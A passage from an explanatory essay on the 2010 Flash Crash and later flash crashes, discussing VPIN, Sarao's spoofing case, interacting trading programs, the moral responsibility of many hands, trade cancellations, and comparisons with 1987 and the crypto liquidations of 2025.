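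In *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012), published by the CFA Institute, Ananth Madhavan measured how fragmented each security's trading was across venues. He found that this fragmentation helps explain which prices moved most wildly. Funds that traded at stub-quote prices tended to have the most fragmented trading. This finding fits the second crisis, in single shares and funds, but not the first, because the E-mini trades on only one venue.

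### Was the trouble visible beforehand?

*The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) argues that the order flow had shown warning signs for hours before the crash. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, because the price then moves against whatever they have just bought or sold. The paper calls order flow from these better-informed traders toxic. Market makers who suspect that order flow is toxic protect themselves by quoting less or leaving the market.

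Toxicity can't be observed directly, so VPIN, short for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", estimates it from how one-sided trading has been. The calculation divides trading into buckets of equal volume, each a fiftieth of an average day's. In the E-mini, with about 2.4 million contracts a day, a bucket would hold 48,000. If sellers started the trades in 30,000 of those contracts and buyers in the other 18,000, the imbalance is 12,000, or 25% of the bucket. VPIN is the average of this percentage over the last 50 buckets.

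Easley and his co-authors found abnormally high readings on their measure of one-sided trading in the hours before the crash. If they are right, one-sided selling had been driving market makers away well before 2:32, which would help explain why the order book was so thin when the big sale began. An exchange or regulator could also watch the measure and act early.

Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko rejected these findings in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). In their calculations, VPIN did not reach its record high until after the crash. They also found it predicted volatility poorly over short periods, and that most of its predictive power came mechanically from the pace of trading.

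The mechanical problem with VPIN is that it can rise simply because trading speeds up. It infers whether trades were buys or sells from whether the price rose or fell over a short interval, such as a minute, rather than checking who started each trade. Suppose every minute counts as all buying or all selling. On an ordinary day, one of VPIN's fixed-volume buckets takes about eight minutes to fill, and the rising and falling minutes largely cancel out. At the pace of the hot-potato trading just before the low, a bucket could fill in less than a quarter of a minute. All of it would then count as one-sided, even though much of it was the same contracts going back and forth.

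Easley and his co-authors defended VPIN in a rejoinder, but the two sides still disagreed about whether it had given a warning before the crash. Bids in the order book can be measured directly, and they fell by more than half before the sale began. That drop is better evidence that the market was weak than any VPIN reading.

### Navinder Sarao's fake orders

In April 2015, the US Department of Justice charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London, with 22 counts including fraud and market manipulation. The CFTC also sued him. Both accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders about supply or demand.

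Sarao had adapted ordinary trading software for the purpose. According to Aldrich and colleagues' account of the criminal complaint, his program typically offered 600 contracts for sale at each of four price steps, the fourth to the seventh from the best price. At that distance the orders were unlikely to be filled, and the program kept moving them as the market moved. Other traders who saw the 2,400 extra contracts for sale might lower their own prices, and Sarao could trade on the dip. According to the charges, on 6 May he had about $200 million of such orders in the book, changed them 19,000 times, and cancelled them shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

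The CFTC held Sarao at least significantly responsible for the imbalance in the order book, and its expert witness, Terrence Hendershott, found that such imbalances affect later prices. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, with no further time in prison. His plea established that he had deceived other traders, but neither count required prosecutors to prove that he had caused the crash.

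Aldrich and colleagues tested the causal claim using every order visible in the top ten price steps on each side of the book. They confirmed that the imbalance was far above normal in the half hour before the crash. The first four price steps looked fairly balanced, and the excess sell orders were in the deeper steps, where Sarao's program placed its orders. These first findings fit the government's case.

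They then used 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011 to estimate how such an imbalance affects the price over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at those four steps lowered the price by 0.0135 basis points, where a basis point is a hundredth of 1%. On a contract worth $55,000, that is about seven cents, and the smallest possible price change is $12.50. A more elaborate model, which follows the effect for about two minutes, produced figures no larger than 0.02 basis points. In the crash, the price fell by about 5%. Even if Sarao's orders had lowered the price by 0.0135 basis points every five seconds for two hours, the total fall would have been about 0.2%.

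The estimated effect at those price steps is also no longer statistically significant when 6 May is excluded from the sample. That result could easily arise if Sarao was spoofing heavily but harmlessly on a day when prices collapsed for other reasons. Similar imbalances appeared on several days in late April and early May, when he was reportedly doing the same thing, and the market did not crash.

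These are averages over ordinary trading, and an average can miss a rare reaction. Aldrich and colleagues concede that some programs may have been searching the deeper levels of the order book for signals, and that Sarao's orders may have helped cause them to withdraw. Nobody can rule that out without the programs' code. Aldrich and colleagues also consider the possibility that the market was so unstable by then that any of millions of small actions could have triggered the crash, including Sarao's orders or another trader's honest ones.

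### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations concern different minutes or different markets, so they compete less than the arguments between their supporters suggest.

| Explanation | When it could have acted | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sarao's fake orders | Before the steep fall | Similar orders on other days did no visible harm |
| Large, fast sale into a thin book | From 2:32 | The fall was about eight times what the size of the sale predicts |
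| HFTs' ordinary trading | Throughout the fall | HFTs traded the same way on days without a crash |
| Late quotes from New York | From 2:44 | The E-mini was already falling steeply |
| Broken arbitrage | From about 2:44:27 | The selling may itself have broken the link |
| Scattered venues | Mainly after 2:45 | The E-mini trades in only one place |

The evidence best supports a combination of causes, starting with a fast sale into a market with few bids. HFTs then made the fall steeper by taking the last bids at each price, and arbitrage failed, which left sellers in Chicago without New York's buyers for the final minute. Late quotes and scattered trading better explain the damage to individual shares. VPIN is not in the table because it is a disputed measure of a weakness that was already visible in the order book.

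Two of the explanations focus on a single actor. One of them, the official account, can be read as blaming a badly designed sale, and that reading has some merit. Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula implies that selling the same 75,000 contracts at a normal pace would have lowered the price by less than 1%, so there would probably have been no crash that afternoon if the company had sold more slowly. But the sale led to a 5% fall only because many other programs reacted to it. Kyle and Obizhaeva's explanation of why selling quickly lowered the price so much depends on how other traders react to a fast sale, and Aldrich and colleagues reach a similar result with simulated traders. In their model, large sales can produce a flash crash without any news, and the risk depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up bids to slower investors.

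Sarao is the harder case for the argument from precedent because he was the only participant known to have deliberately deceived the others. If his orders had been decisive, the crash would look more like the result of a crime than of programs carrying out their owners' instructions, but the evidence indicates that his orders were not decisive. Even his scheme depended on interaction, since fake orders move prices only when other traders respond to them. He was trying to profit repeatedly from small price movements, and the charges did not depend on his wanting a crash. The available evidence suggests that nobody wanted one, but the mutual fund company's 9% rule, with no limit on price, was the decision that a single principal could most easily have made differently.

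## Did the programs do as they were told, and who was responsible?

Malfunctioning programs could have caused the crash even if nobody wanted it. The argument from precedent requires that each program did roughly what its principal told it to do. Trading records allow a partial test of this because they show what the programs did. But firms keep their code secret, so outsiders have to infer many of the instructions from the trading.

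| Program | Instruction | Did the program obey? | Was the instruction sensible on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund company's execution algorithm | Sell 75,000 E-minis at 9% of the last minute's volume | Yes | The hedge was; the lack of a price limit is disputed |
| HFTs' programs | Trade fast and keep holdings small | Apparently | Yes |
| Trading firms' automatic pauses | Stop trading when prices move too sharply | Yes | Yes |
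| Small investors' stop-loss orders | Sell at any price once the share falls to a set level | Yes | Usually, though risky without a minimum price |

The evidence that a program followed its instructions is strongest for the sell program. CFTC chairman Gary Gensler testified two weeks after the crash that one seller accounted for about 9% of E-mini trading between 2:32 and 2:51 p.m. (Senate Banking Committee, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010). That is the rate the fund company had chosen, so the program met its target over the whole sale, although it fell behind in the minutes when prices dropped fastest.

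The HFTs' position limits are not public, but their small holdings and unchanged trading pattern suggest that their programs were following their usual instructions. The slower market makers' trading pattern did change, but the records don't show whether their programs were following separate rules for extreme conditions or people had taken over.

The stop-loss orders and automatic pauses also worked as designed, although it was firms' staff, not their programs, who decided when to resume trading.

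The main explanations for the E-mini's fall don't involve a trading program that departed from its owner's instructions. Some equipment did fail that afternoon, most clearly the New York Stock Exchange's price feed.

### Why careful firms left together

In her written testimony for the same hearing, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, SEC chairman Mary Schapiro (2010) reported that some previously active firms had withdrawn after prices fell rapidly. She thought they "may have acted appropriately under current rules", since their risk models may have indicated too much danger.

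Those rules required little of them. Nobody was obliged to make a market in the E-mini. Some market makers in shares had to keep quoting, but Schapiro told the senators that the markets had dropped many such obligations over the years. One was the duty to quote close to the market price, and without it market makers could post stub quotes. By the date of the hearing, the SEC had found no evidence that any market maker obliged to stay in the market had withdrawn.

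Senator Jim Bunning, who had worked in the securities business for 31 years, thought market makers should never be free to leave the market "unless they are belly up". Schapiro took the milder position that firms receiving benefits for making a market, such as rebates or easier capital requirements, should accept duties in return. Either change would have given the firms different rules, but neither speaker had evidence that firms had broken the existing ones.

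In economic theory, firms also have a reason to hold back. Kirilenko and colleagues describe a model by Weill in which market makers with limited capital buy nothing while the price is dropping, then start to buy when they expect the selling to ease. On 6 May the intermediaries in the E-mini were somewhat more helpful, buying a little as the price fell.

An invented example shows how caution can spread. Five firms are bidding for a share during a steep fall in its price. If all five keep bidding, the price steadies and each earns $100. If four leave, the price keeps dropping and the fifth, as the only buyer, loses $5,000. A firm that leaves earns nothing. Suppose each firm expects that the other four will either all stay or all leave. Staying then makes money on average only if the chance that they all stay is above 5,000 in 5,100, or about 98%.

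All five firms would do better if they all stayed, and each would stay if it could count on the others. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. A firm that is 90% confident in the other four should still leave, so if all five are 90% confident, all five leave. The share then has no bids, although no firm wanted that or misjudged its own interests. A real market maker also has to consider that the price may be falling because of bad news, in which case staying could lose money even if the others stay.

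### Ten obedient agents

The same kind of result is possible without market makers or a large seller. Suppose ten people own shares in a company, and each tells an agent to sell if the price falls by a set percentage from its morning level. The limit is 2% for the first owner, 3% for the second, and so on up to 11% for the tenth. Bad news then lowers the price by 2%. The table compares the outcomes if each sale lowers the price by another 0.9 percentage points and if each lowers it by another 1.1.

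| Agent's limit | Fall it sees if each sale costs 0.9 points | Sells? | Fall it sees if each sale costs 1.1 points | Sells? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | Yes | 2.0% | Yes |
| 3% | 2.9% | No | 3.1% | Yes |
| 4% | 2.9% | No | 4.2% | Yes |
| 5% | 2.9% | No | 5.3% | Yes |
| 6% | 2.9% | No | 6.4% | Yes |
| 7% | 2.9% | No | 7.5% | Yes |
| 8% | 2.9% | No | 8.6% | Yes |
| 9% | 2.9% | No | 9.7% | Yes |
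| 10% | 2.9% | No | 10.8% | Yes |
| 11% | 2.9% | No | 11.9% | Yes |
| **Final fall** | **2.9%** | | **13.0%** | |

With the smaller effect, the first agent's sale takes the fall to 2.9%. The second agent doesn't sell until the fall reaches 3%, so the selling stops. With the larger effect, the first sale takes the fall to 3.1%, which triggers the second agent. The second sale takes the fall to 4.2%, which triggers the third agent, and so on until all ten have sold and the price is down 13%.

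The ten instructions are identical in both cases. The only difference is how far one sale moves the price, which depends on how many bids are waiting in the order book. A sale triggers another if it lowers the price by at least one percentage point, the gap between one owner's limit and the next.

Testing the agents separately would not reveal the danger. If each were tested alone with a 2% shock, nine of the ten would correctly do nothing, and the other would sell once. Each owner could read every line of their agent's code and still not know whether the day would end with a fall of 3% or 13%.

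In the larger fall, every agent is also a necessary cause of what follows its sale. If we remove the agent with the 6% limit, the fall stops at 6.4%, because the next agent doesn't sell until the fall reaches 7%. Removing any other agent likewise stops the fall at the figure in its row. Removing the first agent prevents 11 percentage points of the fall, while removing the last prevents only 1.1.

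The example leaves out buyers who come in when prices are low. Such buyers did return on 6 May, and if enough of them arrive early, they break a chain like this one. The agents in the example also cannot reason about one another, so it doesn't show whether agents with that ability would do better.

### Was the sale simply careless?

A simpler reading of 6 May is that one firm gave a bad order. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, a trade-press column on the regulators' final report, says the cause was a badly timed trade by someone who didn't know the full depth of the market, not a systemic problem. Daly questions whether it was wise to push such a large order through so quickly with a "fire-and-forget algorithm". If this is right, the main lesson of the crash is that people should write better instructions.

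The company set the 9% limit as a precaution to keep the sale from moving the price, but it failed because everyone else was trading so much. Gensler told the senators that on other days the limit would have spread the sale over several hours. By his figures, E-mini volume in that half hour was about ten times normal. The sale took about 19 minutes, so at normal volume the same instruction would have taken a little over three hours. Gensler also described investors picking such an algorithm from a pull-down menu with a few clicks, and the CFTC sent staff to look at the menus.

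A price limit would have weakened the company's protection against a falling market, which was the reason it was selling futures. A program set to stop after a 3% fall would have stopped with the hedge unfinished and the market still falling. In hindsight, stopping would have been better because prices recovered, but in a lasting crash the limit would have left the company with larger losses.

The objection is stronger if the missing safeguard is a limit on speed. A ceiling of 500 contracts a minute would have let the company finish in two and a half hours and kept the program from speeding up when volume jumped. Leaving out such a limit was careless, because anyone who tied the pace of a sale to volume could have asked what would happen if volume rose tenfold.

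Even if the instruction was careless, the program followed it, and the company did not ask for a crash. Daly also concedes that it "could have happened to anyone", which somewhat weakens the claim that the trouble wasn't systemic. If any competent trader could make the same mistake, an ordinary misjudgement could do enormous damage in that market. The example of the ten agents also shows that a chain of sales can happen without a careless instruction, since a personal limit of 6% or 7% is reasonable.

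The crash is better evidence that programs can jointly cause harm by following their instructions than that they can do so when those instructions are sensible. The most important instruction in the crash had a flaw that the program's owner might have noticed.

### The problem of many hands

In *Crash Cart*, his response to the final report, CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit". About 250 firms had traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. With so many contributors, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, or for how much of it.

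In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute to each decision. He preferred to look for personal responsibility, and rejected the common answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) extends the argument to disasters such as oil spills and bank failures.

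Thompson starts from the standard view that people are morally responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. The usual test of causation is that the outcome would not have happened without them, and all ten owners in the example above meet this test for the 13% fall. But Thompson points out that being one of many causes doesn't make someone *the* cause, or responsible for the whole outcome. To single someone out, we usually need to show that they departed from what we expect of a person in that position, for example by neglecting a duty, and none of the ten owners did.

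The test has a gap when there are more causes than the outcome needs. Suppose each sale in the example lowers the price by 2.2 points instead. The price then falls 24%, or 21.8% if we remove any one agent except the first. Nine owners can each say that the price would have collapsed even without them. Thompson rejects this excuse because, if it worked for one of them, it would work for all the others, and nobody would be responsible. He counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. A trading firm therefore can't escape responsibility merely by pointing out that other firms were selling too.

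Ignorance is a better excuse, and most participants on 6 May had it, since none of them could see the others' instructions. For Thompson, though, ignorance doesn't excuse people who should have known that mistakes of the same kind were likely, even if they couldn't have predicted the particular one. The fund company could have known that volume sometimes jumps, although it couldn't have known that HFTs would trade 27,000 contracts with almost no change in their holdings.

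Firms that stopped quoting can argue that they were, in a sense, forced to. Thompson compares officials who say they had no choice to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, but we should judge him by the options he had. A market maker on 6 May could leave the market, stay and risk a large loss, or keep bidding for smaller quantities, as some did. If any firms deserve blame, it is those that left when they could safely have stayed on a smaller scale.

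Thompson accepts that this method has limits, because the harm may still be larger than all the individual faults put together after investigators have assigned all the individual blame they can. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who are more sceptical, argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) that philosophers are "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases, mainly because of faults in the philosophers' method. In later work, Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it.

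Fragmentation fits much of the Flash Crash. The fund company chose a rule that let its sale speed up, market makers left in place the one-cent quotes that made one-cent trades possible, and the exchanges had different rules for slowing trading in the same shares. Thompson advises describing an outcome as specifically as possible before asking who is responsible for it. There may be no good answer to who caused the crash, but there is one to who left a bid of one cent for Accenture. Navinder Sarao was convicted of deceiving other traders, but the conviction did not establish that he was responsible for the crash. The case of the ten owners is closer to a true void, because each acted reasonably on what they knew and nobody seems to be at fault for the 13% fall.

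Thompson proposes shifting attention from the outcome to the design of the organisation. Someone should be responsible for looking for and correcting structural faults, and should answer for failing to do so. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, but the people who know an organisation best often depend on it.

A stock market is harder to oversee than the organisations Thompson had in mind, because it has no single management. The exchanges and regulators are the nearest equivalent, and on this view they carry some of the responsibility. Bunning said that nobody in government had considered how a decade of rule changes worked together. He added that at least one person commenting on the SEC's review of market structure had suggested that such a sudden drop could happen.

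The regulators were also poorly informed. Schapiro said shares traded in 50 to 70 venues, depending on how one counts, and that no single record covered all of them. Her staff had to combine records in different formats on computers that sometimes stalled under the load. The exchanges knew more about their own systems but were less independent, because they competed with each other for business.

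### Who lost money, and which trades the exchanges cancelled

Most of the trillion dollars lost that afternoon was lost only on paper. An investor who did nothing ended the day down about as much as the overall market; the Dow fell 3.2%. People who sold near the bottom lost more, and whoever bought from them and held on made the corresponding gain.

Many of those sellers were small investors, and many held exchange-traded funds. Schapiro said that more than a quarter of all such funds briefly fell to less than half their 2 p.m. price. One fund company reported that 14 of its funds had traded at 15 cents a share or less. Yet the companies had no significant trouble managing the funds that day and calculated their closing values as usual. The funds' holdings had recovered by the close, but investors who had already sold did not benefit.

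After the market closed, officials from the stock exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. This cancelled almost 21,000 trades in 326 securities. The CME cancelled no futures trades. Gensler explained that futures exchanges had clear, tight rules, which required one of the parties to object within minutes.

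Because of the 60% cutoff, investors who sold at nearly the same price could end up with very different losses. Suppose a share traded at $50 at 2:40, and two investors each sold 100 shares during the crash, one at $20.00 and the other at $20.50. The first sale was 60% below the earlier price, so the exchanges cancelled it and the investor got back shares that were soon worth about $5,000 again. The second sale was 59% below, so the exchanges let it stand, and that investor kept $2,050 and lost almost $3,000.

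Bunning asked about people who had sold Procter & Gamble at the bottom. He remembered a trade at $37, although the recorded low was $39.37, and the shares had been at about $61. At either price, the fall was far short of the 60% line for cancelling trades, so the sale stood. Senator Charles Schumer asked about the larger group who had sold when their shares were down 20% or 30% and had lost thousands of dollars. Schapiro said the line "feels quite arbitrary", and that the SEC was checking whether brokers had met their duty to get small investors the best available price.

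Bunning thought the exchanges should not have cancelled any trades, because the markets appeared to have worked according to their rules. In his view, the cancellations were a "bailout" for sellers who had chosen to use market orders. His argument depends on the programs having followed their instructions. Although the exchanges acted under rules for "clearly erroneous" trades, only the prices looked like errors, and the stop-loss orders and matching systems had done what they were supposed to do.

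The best argument against Bunning concerns stub quotes. When an investor sold Accenture for one cent, neither the buyer nor the seller had expected to trade at that price, so cancelling such a trade takes away nothing that either was trying to get. This doesn't apply to a buyer who deliberately bid $20 for a $50 share while others were leaving the market. A rule cancelling stub-quote trades would therefore have been easier to defend than a fixed percentage cutoff, especially one the exchanges chose after they knew the prices.

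Cancellations can also cause losses for traders who buy during a crash, when buyers are needed. Suppose a trader bought 100 of the $50 shares at $18 and resold them a minute later at $45, for a profit of $2,700. The exchanges would cancel the purchase, which was 64% below the earlier price, but not the resale, which was 10% below. The trader would then owe 100 shares and have to buy them at about $50, for a loss of about $500. Schapiro warned the senators that cancellations discourage people from buying at very low prices, because they can't be sure their trades will stand.

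## Do automated markets keep producing such events?

A loop of automatic selling had already hit US markets in 1987, when people on trading floors still carried out most orders. Since 2010, prices in several markets have moved sharply and recovered within minutes, and researchers have counted thousands of small flash crashes in single shares. Many of these events had a different cause from the crash of 6 May.

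### A slower loop in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day fall, according to Bernhardt and Eckblad's *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. Many large funds were then using portfolio insurance, a rule for selling shares or index futures as the market falls and buying them back as it rises. The aim was to limit losses more cheaply than by buying options.

Here is a simple rule of this kind, with invented numbers. A fund owns $100 million of shares and doesn't want to end up with less than $80 million. Its rule is to hold shares worth five times whatever it has above that floor. It has $20 million to spare, so it can keep all $100 million in shares. If the market falls 4%, the fund is worth $96 million and has only $16 million to spare. It may now hold just $80 million of shares, so it must sell $16 million of them.

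One fund can do that easily. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the task force that investigated the crash recalls that such rules covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. If the rule in the example had applied to all those shares, a 4% fall would have required sales of roughly $10 billion to $14 billion.

Those sales lower the price again, which leads to more sales. Suppose the selling that follows each 1% fall pushes the market down by another r%. Bad news that would have lowered prices by d% on its own then lowers them by d + dr + dr² + … percent, which equals d/(1 − r) if r is below 1. If r is 0.5, a 4% fall becomes 8%. If r is 0.8, it becomes 20%. If r is 1 or more, the selling stops only when the funds have nothing left to sell or new buyers arrive. The mutual fund company's program in 2010 responded to volume instead of price, but its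 selling also helped to raise the volume, which led it to sell more.

*Stock Market Crashes* (1993), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, calls this the cascade theory and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. According to the theory, portfolio insurers' selling pushed the price of futures below the price of the shares, and arbitrage then spread the selling from Chicago to New York, as it did in 2010.

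The CFTC (1988) doubted that a cascade of mechanical selling caused the 1987 crash. It argued that the cascade explained at most a brief realignment between futures and shares, which itself resulted from a general change in what investors thought shares were worth. The slow recovery gives this view some support. If mechanical selling had been the only cause, prices should have rebounded when it ended, as they did in 2010, but the Dow took nearly two years to regain its earlier level. However, the size of the sales accounts for about half of the fall under Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula. The selling rules probably made a real decline larger and faster, which is also how Bernhardt and Eckblad describe their effect.

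### Six episodes since 2010

The later episodes look alike on a price chart, but their triggers have little in common.

| Episode | Trigger | Size and speed | Recovery | Finding or main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Faulty software at one firm | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | Knight lost over $460 million | SEC fined Knight for weak controls |
| US shares, 23 April 2013 | Hoax tweet | About 1% in a few minutes | Within minutes | Hackers had taken over a news agency's account |
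| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | None identified | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 points in minutes | Within the same 12 minutes | Five agencies found no single cause |
| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Unclear | Over 6% in two minutes, about 9% at worst | Most of it within minutes | Several factors, including the hour |
| Nordic shares, 2 May 2022 | Mistyped order at Citigroup | Swedish index fell 6.8% in five minutes | Quick, nearly complete | UK regulators fined Citigroup's London unit |
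| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | US threat of new tariffs on China | Bitcoin fell over 10%, many smaller coins far more | Partial | Automatic liquidations added to the selling |

Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, differs from the other cases because its program did not do what the firm wanted. Staff had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and old code on the eighth began sending orders repeatedly. While handling 212 customer orders, the firm made about 4 million unintended trades. This was an expensive but ordinary software fault, so the case does not satisfy premise 2 of the argument from precedent, that each agent roughly obeys its principal.

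The 2013 episode began when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Some trading programs scan the news for such words, while others react only to prices and would have sold without any information about the White House. The hackers intended to deceive, but the speed and size of the fall in prices depended on how thousands of other people and programs responded.

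The Treasury market fits the 2010 pattern better, although prices there went up first. On 15 October 2014, the price of ten-year US government bonds rose and fell back between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., with no news large enough to explain the move. This is one of the world's most heavily traded markets, so heavy trading evidently doesn't guarantee liquidity at every moment.

Sterling fell early in the Asian morning, when few people in London or New York were at work. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) attributed the fall to a combination of factors and emphasized the time of day. As in May 2010, a burst of selling reached a market with few bids.

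The closest parallel to the mutual fund company's sale is Citigroup's mistake in May 2022. A trader in London wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but entered an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which was to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. Trading was thin because it was a public holiday in Britain. The algorithm worked as instructed and had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order.

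### When the exchange is part of the loop

In the 2010 crash, CME's system did not take part in the selling and could interrupt it. Many cryptocurrency exchanges, by contrast, make sales themselves under their own rules, and on 10 October 2025 those sales helped drive prices down.

These exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money. Suppose a customer puts up $10, borrows $90 and buys $100 worth of a coin. A 10% fall in the coin's price wipes out the customer's $10, and any further fall would cost the lender. To prevent that, the exchange automatically sells the coins a little earlier, say after a 9% fall, which is called liquidation. The sale lowers the price further, which may trigger the liquidation of a second customer who put up $11 for every $89 borrowed, and then a third.

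Liquidation works like a stop-loss order that the exchange imposes on everyone who borrows. In an early case on 22 June 2017, a sell order worth millions of dollars pushed the price of Ethereum on a single exchange, GDAX, from $317.81 to $224.48. That fall triggered about 800 stop-loss and liquidation orders, and the price briefly fell to 10 cents.

In October 2025 the same process ran on many exchanges at once, and they liquidated positions worth about $19 billion in a day. Two other rules made matters worse. Some exchanges have a last-resort procedure, auto-deleveraging, that closes customers' winning positions when there isn't enough money to cover the losers' debts. A trader who had balanced a bet on rising prices with one on falling prices could lose the second and keep only the first. Exchanges also have rules for valuing the coins that customers pledge as security. On Binance, the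 largest exchange, the price of USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had pledged it appeared to have less security, so the system liquidated some of their positions. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation for failures of this kind.

Each rule protects an exchange from unpaid debts, and an exchange without one might go bankrupt in a crash. But an exchange that has to sell when prices fall can't also be a neutral party that slows the fall.

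### Falls that take days

A steep fall and rebound that take hours and have an obvious cause are not a flash crash. *Nasdaq Plunges 4.6% Before Dramatic Rebound* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq index fell as much as 4.6% on the morning of 25 November 2026 and recovered part of the loss later that day, as investors worried about AI, inflation and tariffs. The S&P 500 had lost well over 5% the previous week.

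Kawa (2026), in *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*, saw little outright panic in that week's fall. Option prices implied that shares would still move fairly independently, whereas in a panic they tend to fall together. Small investors on the trading app Robinhood bought heavily on Thursday and then, after a night to think about it, sold more shares in individual companies on Friday than on any other day of the year.

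### Thousands of very small crashes

Famous crashes are a poor guide to how often such events happen, because people remember the most dramatic ones. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much smaller events. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times in a row and losing more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as a rise meeting the same thresholds. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about twelve per trading day.

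Johnson and colleagues found that the distribution of event sizes changed at durations of around one second. The sizes of longer events followed a power law, in which each doubling of size makes events rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down when they included crashes shorter than about 0.65 seconds or spikes shorter than about 0.95 seconds. A chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. The researchers inferred that people drop out at shorter timescales and the market enters an "all-machine phase". They published a later version as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

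Their explanation is crowding. In their model, N traders watch the last m price movements, each recorded as up or down, and there are 2^(m+1) distinct strategies for responding. Programs that must act in milliseconds have to be simple, so m is small. If there are more traders than strategies, many traders end up using the same one by accident and all buy or sell together. For 1,000 traders with m = 12, there are 8,192 strategies, and the model's formulas give a typical price swing of about 30 units. If the same number of traders, trading no more aggressively, have m = 3, there are only 16 strategies, so more of them act alike and the typical swing is at least 144 units.

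The change at one second is only circumstantial evidence that this describes real markets, because Johnson and colleagues didn't know who had made the trades, and a rival explanation accounts for most of the events they could have been looking at. If it did describe real markets, it would strongly support the argument from precedent.

In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined 5,140 of these events from four turbulent months and attributed them to a feature of US trading rules. An order may not skip a better price on another exchange, but this rule protects only the best price on each exchange, not the bids below it. A trader can therefore use an intermarket sweep order to sell to the best bid on every exchange at once and then keep selling to lower bids on just one.

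Suppose exchanges A and B each have bids for 100 shares at $40.00. The next bids on A are for 100 shares each at $39.80, $39.60 and $39.40, while B has bids for another 900 at $39.99. A trader sells 500 shares with a sweep, sending 100 to B and 400 to A. The price on A drops 1.5%, to $39.40, although buyers on B would have taken the last 300 shares at $39.99.

About 68% of the events began with sweeps. On 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 0.4 seconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were sweeps, and then recovered at once. Golub and colleagues still think HFTs probably caused the events, because ordinary investors can't send sweeps and the events were so fast, but they present this as speculation.

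Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, reached a similar result without knowing which orders were sweeps. They found 5,529 events in large US companies' shares in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single market order, which a person could have sent, moved the best price by at least half a percent. In over 40%, one such order met the whole 0.8% threshold. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so it is hard to reconstruct exactly what happened within an event.

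In 2008 Goldman Sachs shares had 124 of these events and Apple shares had nine. Apple's order book was densely filled, while Goldman's had many price levels with no orders, so an order of the same size would have moved Goldman's price much further.

If one order causes the whole movement, nobody else's program has to react to it, so the explanation doesn't need premise 3 of the argument, that the agents react to one another. A miniature crash of this kind is just a large sale in a thin order book. Interaction could explain only why the book was thin. Golub and colleagues found that in 38% of their events, the best publicly displayed price disappeared before anyone traded at it, so some firms were pulling their orders just as others wanted to trade against them.

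More recent data also point to gaps in the order book. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) studied 100 heavily traded US shares from each year and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 492 happened on one day, when investors who had bet against certain shares had to buy them back quickly, and 444 of those were in American Airlines. Without that day, the number still rose by 84%, although only 81 companies were in both years' samples. The gap between the best bid and offer typically widened just before an event, and most events came shortly after regular trading opened or closed, when traders cancel many orders.

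Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter whether HFTs, other programs or people are trading. Their evidence can't establish this because the records didn't identify the traders, but it does show that such events continued long after 2010.

### Rarer in single shares, more often together

Whether sudden price breaks are becoming more common depends on which kind is counted. In *Market quality breakdowns in equities*, Gao and Mizrach (2016) counted extreme falls that reversed within the trading day, going back to 1993, well before high-frequency trading was widespread. The average daily frequency was 1.03% for 1993 to 2013, but only 0.34% for 2010 to 2013. Their earlier working paper gave an average of 0.64% for 1993 to 2011, so the level evidently depends on the method. Both versions, however, report a significant decline after the US adopted its current trading rules in the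 2000s. Golub and colleagues blame these same rules for sweeps. The two findings are compatible if the rules made large reversals over a day rarer and tiny ones within a second more common.

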